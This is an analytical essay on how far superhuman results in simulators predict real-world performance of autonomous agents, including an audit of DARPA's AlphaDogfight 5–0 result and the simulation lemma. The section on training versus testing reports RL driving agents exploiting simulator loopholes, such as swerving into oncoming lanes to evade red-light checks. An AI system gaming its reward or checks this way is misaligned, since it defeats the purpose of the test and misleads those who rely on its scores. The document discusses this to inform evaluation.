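# How far superhuman performance in simulation predicts real-world behaviour of autonomous agents

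## What it means for simulated performance to carry over

An autonomous agent is a program that controls something, such as an aircraft, a robot arm or a car, without a person choosing each action. Engineers do much of their training and testing of such agents in simulators, and in some simulators the agents now beat expert humans. Such a win doesn't settle how the same agent will perform in the real world. In August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), from DARPA, a US military research agency. When DARPA and the Air Force later put AI agents in control of a real F-16 against human pilots, officials declined to give the outcome, citing classification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus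 on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so the public can't compare it with the simulated result.

### How an agent learns in a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes how a situation would change in response to an agent's actions. Given the state of a drone and a command to its motors, it computes where the drone will be a fraction of a second later. Repeating this step many times produces a simulated flight. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and is usually a neural network.

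One example is Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly through gates, described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). At each step, Swift's policy takes in 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and four for its previous command. It outputs four numbers, a total thrust and three rates of rotation.

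In reinforcement learning, designers define a reward rather than program the flying itself, and the policy improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Swift's reward increased as the drone got closer to the gate, with further terms for smooth commands and for keeping the gate in the camera's view. Hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space reduced the reward by 5 points and ended the attempt.

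Swift's main training run took 100 million steps, which one workstation completed in 50 minutes, or about 33,000 steps a second. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that recent driving simulators can run hundreds of thousands of steps a second. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained one of their policies on 630 years of simulated driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Collecting that much driving on public roads would be impractical, and letting an untrained policy drive there would be dangerous. Besides speed, cost and safety, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point to repeatability in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. A simulator can repeat a flight under identical conditions, which is never quite possible in real air.

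If the task involves opponents or traffic, something has to control the other vehicles. One option is self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other side's adapts to it, and then the roles swap. A known weakness of self-play is that a policy can overfit to one opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones.

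These methods had their best-known successes in games such as Go and StarCraft, where, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, the agent trains in an exact replica of the test conditions. A drone simulator only approximates real flight, so a policy trained in it must eventually work in conditions that differ from its training.

### Two meanings of "gap"

Write J(π, M) for the expected performance of policy π in environment M, which may be a simulator or the real world. In full, it is the expected value of

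r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over everything that varies between attempts, such as wind, sensor noise and starting position. If the drone simply scores 1 for passing the gate and 0 for failing, with no discount, J is the probability that it passes.

The sim-to-real gap of a policy is then

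Gap(π) = J(π, simulator) − J(π, reality).

A drone that passes the gate 95% of the time in the simulator and 80% of the time in reality has a gap of 15 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute value of this difference the performance gap. The sign is worth keeping, though, because an assessor would respond differently to a positive gap, which means the policy did worse in reality than in the simulator, than to a negative one, which means it did better. Aljalbout and colleagues reserve "reality gap" for differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in air drag, friction or camera images. A policy that tolerates those differences can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is crude.

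Some theory papers use "sim-to-real gap" for another quantity. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define it as the shortfall against the best policy possible in reality:

Shortfall(π) = J(best policy, reality) − J(π, reality).

Both terms of the shortfall are real-world values, so a drone can fall well short of the best possible policy even when its simulated score is accurate. Suppose the best possible policy would pass the gate 98 times in 100. The drone above then has a gap of 15 points and a shortfall of 18. A drone that passes 80 times in 100 both in simulation and in the real world has no gap but the same shortfall.

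Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe the sim-to-real gap as involving the policy's value in simulation, but their formula, like Chen and colleagues', compares two real-world values. This mismatch can mislead readers when someone cites a theorem that bounds "the sim-to-real gap", because the theorem may guarantee that training in the simulator yields a good policy without guaranteeing anything about the accuracy of the policy's simulated score.

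### Four claims that rest on a simulated success

People use simulated successes to argue for at least four kinds of claim. A level claim is a numerical prediction, for example that a drone will pass the gate 90 percent of the time. A rank claim is a comparison, for example that drone A flies better than drone B. A claim of superiority to humans is that the agent does better than a stated group of people on a stated task under stated rules, which is the only useful meaning of "superhuman". A safety claim is that serious failures are rarer than a stated rate, for example one injured bystander per 10,000 flights.

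Some invented success rates show how these come apart.

| | Simulator | Reality | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Drone B | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Human pilot | 75% | 85% | −10 |

The rank claim holds, since A is 10 points better than B in both the simulator and reality. The level claim for A is off by 20 points. The claim that A outperforms humans does not hold, because A is 15 points ahead of the pilot in the simulator but 15 behind in reality. People's performance also differs between simulators and reality, and this pilot may fly worse in a simulator because the controls feel wrong.

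The arithmetic is short. For any two competitors,

(lead of A over B in the simulator) − (lead of A over B in reality) = Gap(A) − Gap(B).

A simulator can be badly wrong about how well each competitor performs and still rank them correctly, provided it is wrong by about the same amount for all of them. That is a reasonable hope when comparing two similar drones, but much less so when comparing a machine with a human, because the simulator may change what each of them can sense. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the agent in the 2020 dogfights had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, which never happens in combat.

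In one robot manipulation test, a simulator got a perfect score for ranking policies even though it underestimated how often each would succeed. *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a system for generating simulated scenes, compares three policies on stacking dishware. They succeeded 100, 100 and 40 percent of the time in reality, and 34, 64 and 0 percent in the simulator, so every simulated rate was at least 36 points too low. Yet the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of how badly a simulator misorders policies, was zero, the best possible value. MMRV weights each misordered pair by the difference between the two policies' real success rates, so it adds nothing for the simulator's 30-point gap between the first two policies, which tied in reality. Anyone choosing between those two on simulated scores would have seen a clear winner, although the real trials showed no difference,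 possibly because the task was too easy to reveal one.

A simulator can also predict each agent's performance closely and still rank the agents wrongly. If drone A goes from 90 percent in the simulator to 88 in reality, and drone B from 89 to 91, each prediction is off by only two points, but the ranking flips. Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger reversal when they compared racing methods in an idealised simulation, with simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position. A method that follows a precomputed path had the fastest lap, but when they added realistic sensing errors or more accurate aerodynamics, it could not complete a single lap, while Swift still could. The harsher conditions were also simulated, so the result doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap, but it shows that the fastest method in an idealised simulator can fail under more realistic conditions.

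The safety claim gets the least support from the other claims. Suppose drone A passes the gate exactly 90 percent of the time in both simulation and reality, but its failures in the simulator are all wide misses, while one in ten of its real failures ends in the crowd. The level claim holds exactly, yet the drone is too dangerous to use. Aljalbout and colleagues note more generally that policies with equal success rates can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures can be critical. Serious failures are usually rare, which makes them easy to miss. A drone that crashes once in 1,000 flights will complete 100 flights without a crash about nine times out of ten. A simulator can run a million flights, but its crash count is only as accurate as its modelling of rare events, which have the fewest real examples to check it against.

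The safety claim can also hold when the level claim fails. A drone that hovers whenever its sensors disagree might pass 60 percent of real gates instead of the forecast 90 percent and never hurt anyone.

### Training in a simulator and testing in one

A simulator can be used to train policies or to test them, and the two uses have different standards. The robot simulator in *BWM* (2026) does both, generating examples for policies to learn from and running fixed policies to score and rank them. For reinforcement learning, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) defines a simulator's fidelity by how well the policies trained in it perform in the real world. A simulator can meet that standard even if its scores are inaccurate. For example, a drone trained in a simulator with exaggerated gusts might pass 95 percent of real gates but only 70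 percent of simulated ones. The simulator would be good for training, but its score would underestimate the drone's real pass rate by 25 percentage points.

A simulator can also be good enough for testing but not for training. Suppose a simulator is accurate except that a drone can fly through the top bar of a gate unharmed. A policy trained elsewhere will rarely go near the bar, so its simulated score will be close to its real one. A policy trained in that simulator will probably learn to use the shortcut, because reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward.

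Sisask and colleagues saw this happen with cars. In their early experiments, the agents took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. A subtler problem arose at traffic lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it. The training simulator didn't count this as a violation. CARLA, a separate driving simulator, did, and the manoeuvre accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected there. They attributed the other 84 percent to differences in how the two simulators define running a red light, so testing in a second simulator can also introduce problems.

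A good score in the training simulator is therefore weak evidence of performance elsewhere, even when nobody has spotted a loophole. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that driving policies trained by self-play with a simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions in traffic that a self-play policy also controlled. They were less reliable in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, even after 100 billion training steps. Both kinds of traffic were simulated, and traffic with human drivers would differ from both.

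Simulated tests look more trustworthy for policies trained outside the simulator. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) trained four kinds of robot policy on real data only, then tested finished and half-trained versions of each on four tasks, both in reality and in a learned world model. This model is a neural network that simulates the environment by predicting the next observation. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the tasks. This is good evidence that simulated scores can rank policies. But the 20 starting positions for each task came from the range covered by the simulator's own training data, so the results don't show whether the correlation holds in unfamiliar situations.

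A successful check of a simulator does not cover every later policy. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) examines a simulator built from historical records of products. Its forecasts for a new policy fitted better where the company had actually used that policy than where it had used an older one. Some of the difference is to be expected, since the two policies would have produced different results anyway, but it still seems right that a simulator needs checking under the policy it is supposed to judge. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that neither visual realism nor a large set of tasks guarantees that simulated results about policies will match the physical world. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) still treats real-world evaluation as the gold standard, because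 the range of real environments is hard to model.

### What an assessor has to ask

An assessor first has to settle which of the four claims is at stake. The other questions then follow in roughly this order:

1. What did the simulated win measure: against whom, under which rules, and with what information on each side?
2. Where does the simulator differ from the real system, and do those differences matter for this task?
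3. Did the developers train the policy across many simulator settings, or correct the simulator with real measurements, and how well did that work?
4. Has anyone run the same policies in the simulator and in reality, and did the simulated scores forecast the real ones?
5. How many real trials are there, and how much can simulated trials add to them?
6. How did the real tests move from low risk to high, and who could take control?
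7. If the claim is about safety, how rare a failure could the evidence have revealed?
8. If the agent works in software, how closely do its simulated offices and networks resemble real ones, and does it behave differently when it recognises a test?

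## Establishing what a simulated win measured: the AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials ran from September 2019 to August 2020 and ended with the 5–0 win over an F-16 pilot. The organisers, a losing team and several fighter pilots have published accounts of the trials, so outsiders can work out fairly precisely what that score counted. AI agents have since flown real F-16s (King, 2026), but anyone who cites the 2020 score as evidence still needs to know what it measured.

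### The rules of the contest

The trials were a low-cost first step towards Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme that aims to build pilots' trust in AI by automating dogfights. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran them, and its staff describe the set-up in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The laboratory built its simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves.

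*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest from the perspective of Lockheed Martin, which entered an agent. The simulator accepted commands for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It gave each agent its own aircraft's state and the opponent's position, velocity, orientation, rates of rotation and remaining health, all without sensor noise.

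Nobody fired a gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from its nose, about one degree to either side and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. Closer than 500 feet there was no damage at all. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If both survived for 300 simulated seconds, the engagement was a draw.

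DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*. In that trial and the second, in January 2020, they fought opponents the laboratory had built. The weakest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile, while the strongest had learned by self-play without human input. The teams' agents fought each other in a scrimmage in May, and the final took place online on 18–20 August.

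The laboratory trained its agent by self-play against a pool of past versions. Each new version fought opponents from the pool until it reached a set win ratio, then a copy of it joined the pool and the process repeated. The training software picked strong past versions more often than weak ones but kept some variety to limit overfitting. Heron did something similar with a league of 102 agents, which differed in their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the plane.

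Heron trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks. Aviation Week reports billions of dogfights in that training, and The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) reports 4 billion simulations, amounting to at least 12 years of experience. The 4 billion figure probably counts control decisions rather than fights. At the ten decisions per second that Heron used, 4 billion decisions would take just under 13 years, while 4 billion one-minute dogfights would last about 7,600 years.

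### How the two best agents fought

On the last day, the top four teams played a knockout tournament with 20 engagements per match. The two finalists also each fought a human pilot.

| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| Heron v. Aurora (semifinal) | 17–2 |
| Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI (semifinal) | 13–2 |
| Heron v. Lockheed Martin (final) | 16–4 |
| Heron v. human pilot | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin v. human pilot | 5–0 |

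Heron's agent, Falco, won mostly at the merge, when two fighters first pass each other head-on. Falco turned straight towards its opponent, did its damage during the approach and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that smooth control gave it the advantage. Many rivals seemed to adjust their controls 50 times a second, and their aim kept slipping out of the one-degree cone for fractions of a second. Falco adjusted ten times a second, held its aim and kept doing damage during those gaps.

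Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had two layers. The lower layer contained three policies, each able to fight a whole engagement alone. One tried to reach the "control zone", the area behind an opponent where the opponent cannot shake off its pursuer. An "aggressive shooter" earned its largest rewards for close shots, even if they exposed it to a counterattack. A "conservative shooter" earned the same reward for a shot at any range and put more emphasis on evasion. The team trained these policies separately, froze them, and then trained the upper layer, a selector that chose ten times a second which policy would fly the plane. The selector's reward closely followed the contest's damage score.

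PHANG-MAN lost the final despite scoring 7 percent more shots than Falco. Pope and colleagues explain that its shots came from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, where the damage formula awarded the most damage, it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass. They suspect this was because they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten in training to give their agents more practice in shooting positions, which made later passes matter more than in the contest. They also hadn't given the agent its opponent's remaining health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go. When PHANG-MAN survived the opening exchange, it usually gained the better position.

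The 16–4 score therefore depended heavily on who won the opening exchange under a particular damage formula. With weaker guns, or a rule that penalised near-collisions, the margin might have been much smaller, and Heron might not have won.

### Auditing the 5–0 result

Heron's human opponent, call sign Banger, was a pilot from the District of Columbia Air National Guard. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. The five engagements began at various altitudes with neither side at an advantage, but other features of the match favoured one side or the other.

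Perfect information helped Falco, a point made by DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, and by Banger after the match. Hunt notes in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that an agent in a real aircraft would not have perfect vision in every direction or instant knowledge of its opponent's angle and energy, and that a pilot who loses sight of the opponent usually loses the fight. The organisers tried to compensate with a display that showed Banger his opponent's distance and closing speed, pointed an icon towards the other aircraft when it left his view, and flashed red when he was taking damage. These aids gave him more information than a real cockpit would, but he still had to read them and react, while Falco received the numbers directly.

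**Head-on gun attacks** also helped the AI, although the contest rules allowed both sides to make them. Air Force training rules require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on shots. Dan Javorsek, the DARPA programme manager, said the agents routinely broke both limits. Banger said he might not be comfortable taking such a shot, and that the AI exploited this. C. W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot whose analysis The Aviationist summarises, noticed that Banger passed up head-on shots. So the score partly measured a safety habit that human pilots form in peacetime.

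Sources disagree about how much of this advantage would remain in a war. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) argues that a shot that looks unfair in a game would be welcome in combat, where training rules don't apply. But the Center for Public Integrity points out that the 500-foot rule also has a purpose in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. That risk might be acceptable for an expendable drone, but not for a jet with a person on board.

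**The lack of physical strain** helped Banger, the human pilot. Colin Price, a Navy Super Hornet pilot writing in The War Zone, noted that in the last engagement both aircraft held a long turn at 9 G, nine times the normal force of gravity. In a real jet, Banger would have had to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to stay conscious. Price once went home and napped after holding 9 G in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds. But the simulator also helped the machine. Lemoine pointed out that simulators remove the noise, forces and field of view that pilots use to judge what the aircraft is doing, which is why fighter pilots don't practise dogfighting in them. Nobody measured either effect, so it is unknown which was larger.

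Simplified weapons helped the machine. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) describes the guns as essentially laser beams. A real gunner has to aim ahead of a moving target and decide when to fire, and even then Price considers a head-on shot unlikely to hit. Bell acknowledged that, because of the cone, Heron didn't have to teach its agent when to pull a trigger, a skill for which training data are very sparse. The same rule applied to Banger, but it rewarded extremely precise aiming, which was Falco's main strength. Hunt adds that the contest left out missiles, radar, wingmen and concerns about fuel, which ruled out most of the tricks an experienced pilot could have tried.

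**Using a single human opponent** could have biased the result in either direction. A weapons-school graduate is a strong choice, but one pilot can't show how much experts vary. The Aviationist suggests that a keen player of flight-simulator games might have done better than a real pilot, because such players are used to fighting without physical feedback. If so, the match understated what humans can do in this simulator. Pope and colleagues describe their own opponent only as a graduate of the instructor course and give no name or call sign, so this may or may not have been the same pilot.

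The short series gave Banger little time to adapt. He could change tactics and had watched the earlier matches, while the organisers did not let the agents learn during the event. Before the fifth engagement he said that standard tactics weren't working, and he then took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible because Heron's earlier agents had crashed through it in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had trained that weakness away, and Banger lost again, but he survived the opening passes for the first time. The Aviationist reports that he lasted longer in every round. With 50 engagements he might have found a tactic that worked, and a frozen agent could not have adapted to it.

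Most of these items favoured the machine, though the missing G-forces and the freeze on learning did not. No one reran the match with noisy sensors or realistic guns, so the size of each effect is a matter of judgement, and adding the effects up doesn't produce a corrected score.

### What the organisers, the sceptics and the pilots concluded

DeMay and colleagues state in their abstract that the programme showed AI agents could surpass human experts. In their conclusion, they add a qualification missing from the abstract, writing that the top agents beat expert pilots "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Javorsek likewise said in DARPA's announcement that the AI had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment". He told Pressman that pilots never trust anything that exists only in simulation.

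Javorsek described the goal as earning the respect of fighter pilots, and DeMay and colleagues call the human match a showcase. Measuring the agent's advantage over humans was never the main purpose, which helps explain why the human match had five engagements when each match between machines had 20. The demonstration seems to have persuaded at least Banger, who told Aviation Week that he could not honestly deny trusting the AI's fine control.

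Critics thought the set-up had largely decided the outcome. The Aviationist says the rules simplified the AI's task and the scenario favoured Heron. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the event "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it is cool and relatively easy to program. DARPA's Tim Grayson gave a similar reason, describing a dogfight as a closed-world problem that an algorithm can learn very well. Ian McCulloh, then chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, thought "theater" was an oversimplification because the result would prompt useful research, but he agreed that it didn't prove algorithms were ready to replace pilots.

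Hunt makes a good case for the artificial rules, arguing that an early experiment should have few variables so that its result has a clear cause. On this view, the trials tested what an agent could do in a simple fight, and the people who took them as proof about air combat in general were mistaken.

Price accepts that the contest was artificial but still sees three real advantages for the machine: accurate head-on gun attacks, efficient use of speed and altitude, and freedom from the physical limits of a human body. The match results clearly show the accurate shooting, but it relied on noise-free information about the opponent and on the laser-like gun, so it's the advantage most likely to be lost in a real aircraft. Managing speed and altitude depends more on knowing the state of one's own aircraft, so missing information about the opponent should affect it less. The machine's tolerance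 of G-forces is real, but the match provided no evidence for it because Banger's chair never subjected him to any.

### What five wins out of five can show

Suppose that Falco had the same probability p of winning each engagement, and that the engagements were independent. The chance of five straight wins is then p⁵. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which such a sweep would happen only 5 percent of the time:

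p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

The score therefore barely supports the claim that Falco was more likely than not to beat Banger under these rules. It is consistent with near-certain victory, but an agent that wins 80 percent of its engagements would also sweep a series of five about one time in three. Falco would have needed 29 wins in a row to raise the lower bound on its win probability to 0.9.

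By the same method, Heron's 16–4 win over Lockheed Martin gives a lower bound of about 0.60, slightly higher than for the 5–0 win despite the less one-sided score, because it rests on four times as many engagements. PHANG-MAN, which lost heavily to Falco, also beat a human 5–0, so a series of five was too short, or the contest too lopsided, to tell the two agents apart.

Scharre gives the score against Banger as 15–0, which matches Price's count of valid gun attacks (15 for the AI and none for the pilot) rather than the number of engagements. Attacks within one engagement are not independent, since a pilot in a bad position is likely to be hit repeatedly. It would therefore be wrong to count them as 15 independent wins, which would give a lower bound of 0.82 on the AI's win rate.

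Even the five engagements don't fully meet the assumptions, because the starting altitudes varied and Banger changed his tactics. Tiny numerical differences could also change a single result. Pope and colleagues found that PHANG-MAN sometimes won on one type of graphics processor and lost on another, from identical starting conditions. The processors' outputs differed by around one part in a million, and the differences built up over 50 decisions a second. The team solved this by cutting off the surplus decimals. An assessor should therefore ask for many engagements from slightly different starting points.

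The bound of 0.55 also applies only to that pilot, in that simulator, under those rules. If Falco beat Banger a thousand more times in the same simulator, the bound would rise close to 1, but we still wouldn't know how Falco would do with a real radar, a real gun or a different opponent.

### A checklist for claims of superhuman performance

1. Who were the humans, how many took part, and how much practice did they have in this simulator?
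2. What could each side observe, and with how much noise and delay?
3. Did one side hold back because of safety rules or habits that the other side lacked?
4. How did the scoring turn actions into wins, and would the same actions succeed with real equipment?
5. Which physical costs and dangers did the simulator leave out, and whom did that help?
6. Could either side learn between rounds, and was the series long enough for that to matter?
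7. How many independent contests were there, and what is the lower bound on the win probability?
8. Has anyone repeated the contest with the machine's main advantage removed?

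## Why simulated and real results differ, and how faithful a simulator must be

Nobody reran the AlphaDogfight match to find out how much of Falco's lead came from noise-free information. Roboticists have better evidence on such questions because they can run a policy in a simulator and on a real machine, change one thing, and run it again. Their results don't support the common assumption that a more detailed simulator is always better.

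### Where the differences come from

Physical contact is hard to compute because real materials deform under pressure, and touching surfaces can suddenly stick, slip or separate. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save time by using simpler models, such as contact at single points, which can produce forces that don't exist and grasps that come loose. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, had a robot arm thread a cotton rope through a clip, then rebuilt the scene in a simulator and fitted the stiffness of each piece of the rope to video of the real one. When they used one stiffness value for the whole rope, the simulated rope missed the clip. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that the stability of two-legged walking is highly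 sensitive to how contact with the ground is modelled, and that real surfaces change with wear and moisture while most simulated ones don't.

Motors are another source of error. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the requested torque immediately, but a real motor lags behind its command. Its maximum torque also depends on battery voltage, which drops under heavy load, and Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely model batteries. The error is therefore largest when a machine works at its limits, as a racing drone does for most of a lap. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) points out that most successes with fitted motor models come from robots with low gear ratios, whose motors behave almost ideally, so they are weaker evidence for how well such models would work on a heavily geared arm. The paper leaves the simulator unchanged and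 adds a controller to the robot that makes each motor respond like the simple one in the simulator.

Delays also occur between a sensor and the policy. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which trained a robot hand with touch sensors, used cameras to measure how long a touch took to reach the policy and added that delay to the simulator. It also found that the simulator's sideways contact forces were unreliable, so it removed them from the policy's input.

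An agent's observations may differ in content as well as timing. A simulator can give a robot hand an object's exact position, but a real hand has to estimate it from camera images. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists poor calibration, changing light and blocked views among the causes of error. Many simulators imitate such errors by adding independent random noise of a fixed size. Real errors often persist from one moment to the next, so a policy that has learned to average out the noise will still be wrong. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where a robot pushed a T-shaped block into position, a colour mismatch between simulated and real images changed how the robot pushed it.

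Simulated people are even cruder. Aljalbout and colleagues describe them as simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about them. If simulated pedestrians always stop for cars, nothing in training teaches a driving policy to stop for them. The self-play driving policies that did worse in unfamiliar traffic had probably learned to rely on how their training partners behaved.

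Differences in starting conditions are easier to overlook. A simulator can begin each attempt with every object in exactly the right place, which may be impossible in reality. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in simulation to press a bell on a table. When every training scene had the same table height, the policy succeeded in 2.7 percent of real trials. Varying the height in training raised this to 36.9 percent, while varying only the lighting raised it to 12.3 percent. On a hammering task, varying the height raised real success only from 0 to 6.5 percent.

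Finally, the simulator's rules may leave out something that matters in reality. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a simulator with the wrong definition of success will count attempts that would fail in reality as successes. Falco faced no penalty for near-collisions, and a simulator that omits an aircraft's structural limits does not train a policy to stay within them. Real machines also have safety mechanisms that simulators lack, such as virtual walls that a robot cannot cross, or a controlled stop when it loses contact with its controller. A policy trained without these mechanisms may perform badly when they activate.

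### How small errors add up

A wrong prediction at one step changes the agent's situation at the next, so small errors can accumulate. The simulation lemma bounds their total effect. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to analyse agents that learn a model of their environment. Their version uses the error in each transition probability and the number of states, but later authors usually give the simpler form below.

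Let V(s) be a policy's expected discounted reward from state s in reality, and let W(s) be the same policy's expected discounted reward from s in the simulator. Suppose both environments give the same reward, between 0 and Rmax, for the same state and action, and differ only in the probabilities of the next state. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. Suppose the distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions is at most e at every step, and let D be the largest difference between V and W in any state.

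1. The discounted reward can never exceed Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + …, which equals Rmax/(1−γ).
2. The reward at the current step is the same in both environments, so any difference comes from later steps, which the discount factor γ scales down.
3. Part of that difference arises because the simulator gives the wrong probabilities for the next state. Moving a share e of the probability from the worst possible state to the best changes the expected reward by at most e·Rmax/(1−γ).
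4. The rest arises because V and W differ even from the same next state, by at most D.
5. Therefore D ≤ γ·e·Rmax/(1−γ) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives

D ≤ γ·e·Rmax/(1−γ)².

If γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the highest possible total is 100. With e = 0.001, the simulated value can be off by up to 9.9. With e = 0.01, the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing. The formula contains a square because, at γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly the next 100 steps. The simulator can send the agent to a wrong state at any of those steps, and each mistake can change the total by up to 100 steps of reward. The bound is much tighter for shorter tasks. At γ = 0.9, where the highest total is 10, an error of 0.001 changes the value by at most 0.09, or less than 1 percent of the maximum.

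Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the exact worst-case difference between an agent's simulated and real results. Their example uses two environments. In one, the agent earns the full reward at every step forever. In the other, each step carries a probability e of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. If the simulator is the first and reality is the second, the example describes a machine with a fatal fault that the simulator leaves out. With the numbers above, the difference is 9.0 for e = 0.001, close to the lemma's 9.9. For e = 0.01 it is 49.7, about half the lemma's 99. The lemma's figures are too high because its standard proof counts a further e of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced.

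Real differences are usually smaller than this worst case. The bound uses the largest error anywhere, but a policy visits only some states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version, with a larger constant, that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy meets in the simulator. Many errors also don't affect the outcome. Jamieson's lecture notes on statistical reinforcement learning give the exact formula behind the lemma, in which an error counts only to the extent that it changes the value of what follows. For example, if the simulator places a drone slightly too far left, the error has no effect as long as the drone can pass the gate equally well from there. A policy can also correct small errors as it goes, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

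The lemma is of little use for calculating the gap between an actual robot's simulated and real results. In a simulator without randomness, a prediction that is one millimetre off counts as completely wrong, because it puts all the probability on a different state. The total variation distance is then 1 and the bound is uninformative, however good the simulator is. Assessors can still learn from the lemma that long tasks need much more accurate simulators than short ones, and that irreversible failures do the most damage.

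The lemma also limits the harm from training in an inaccurate simulator. Lobel and Parr show that if training finds the best policy for the simulator, that policy's real-world performance falls short of the best possible by at most twice the lemma's bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* argues that because the bound can hardly be improved, researchers should fit simulators differently, concentrating on the errors that affect policies.

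### Why the best simulated scores are too high

Simulator errors that average out for an arbitrary policy may not average out for a trained one. A policy can gain reward from a simulator error as well as from real skill, so training may lead it to states where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour.

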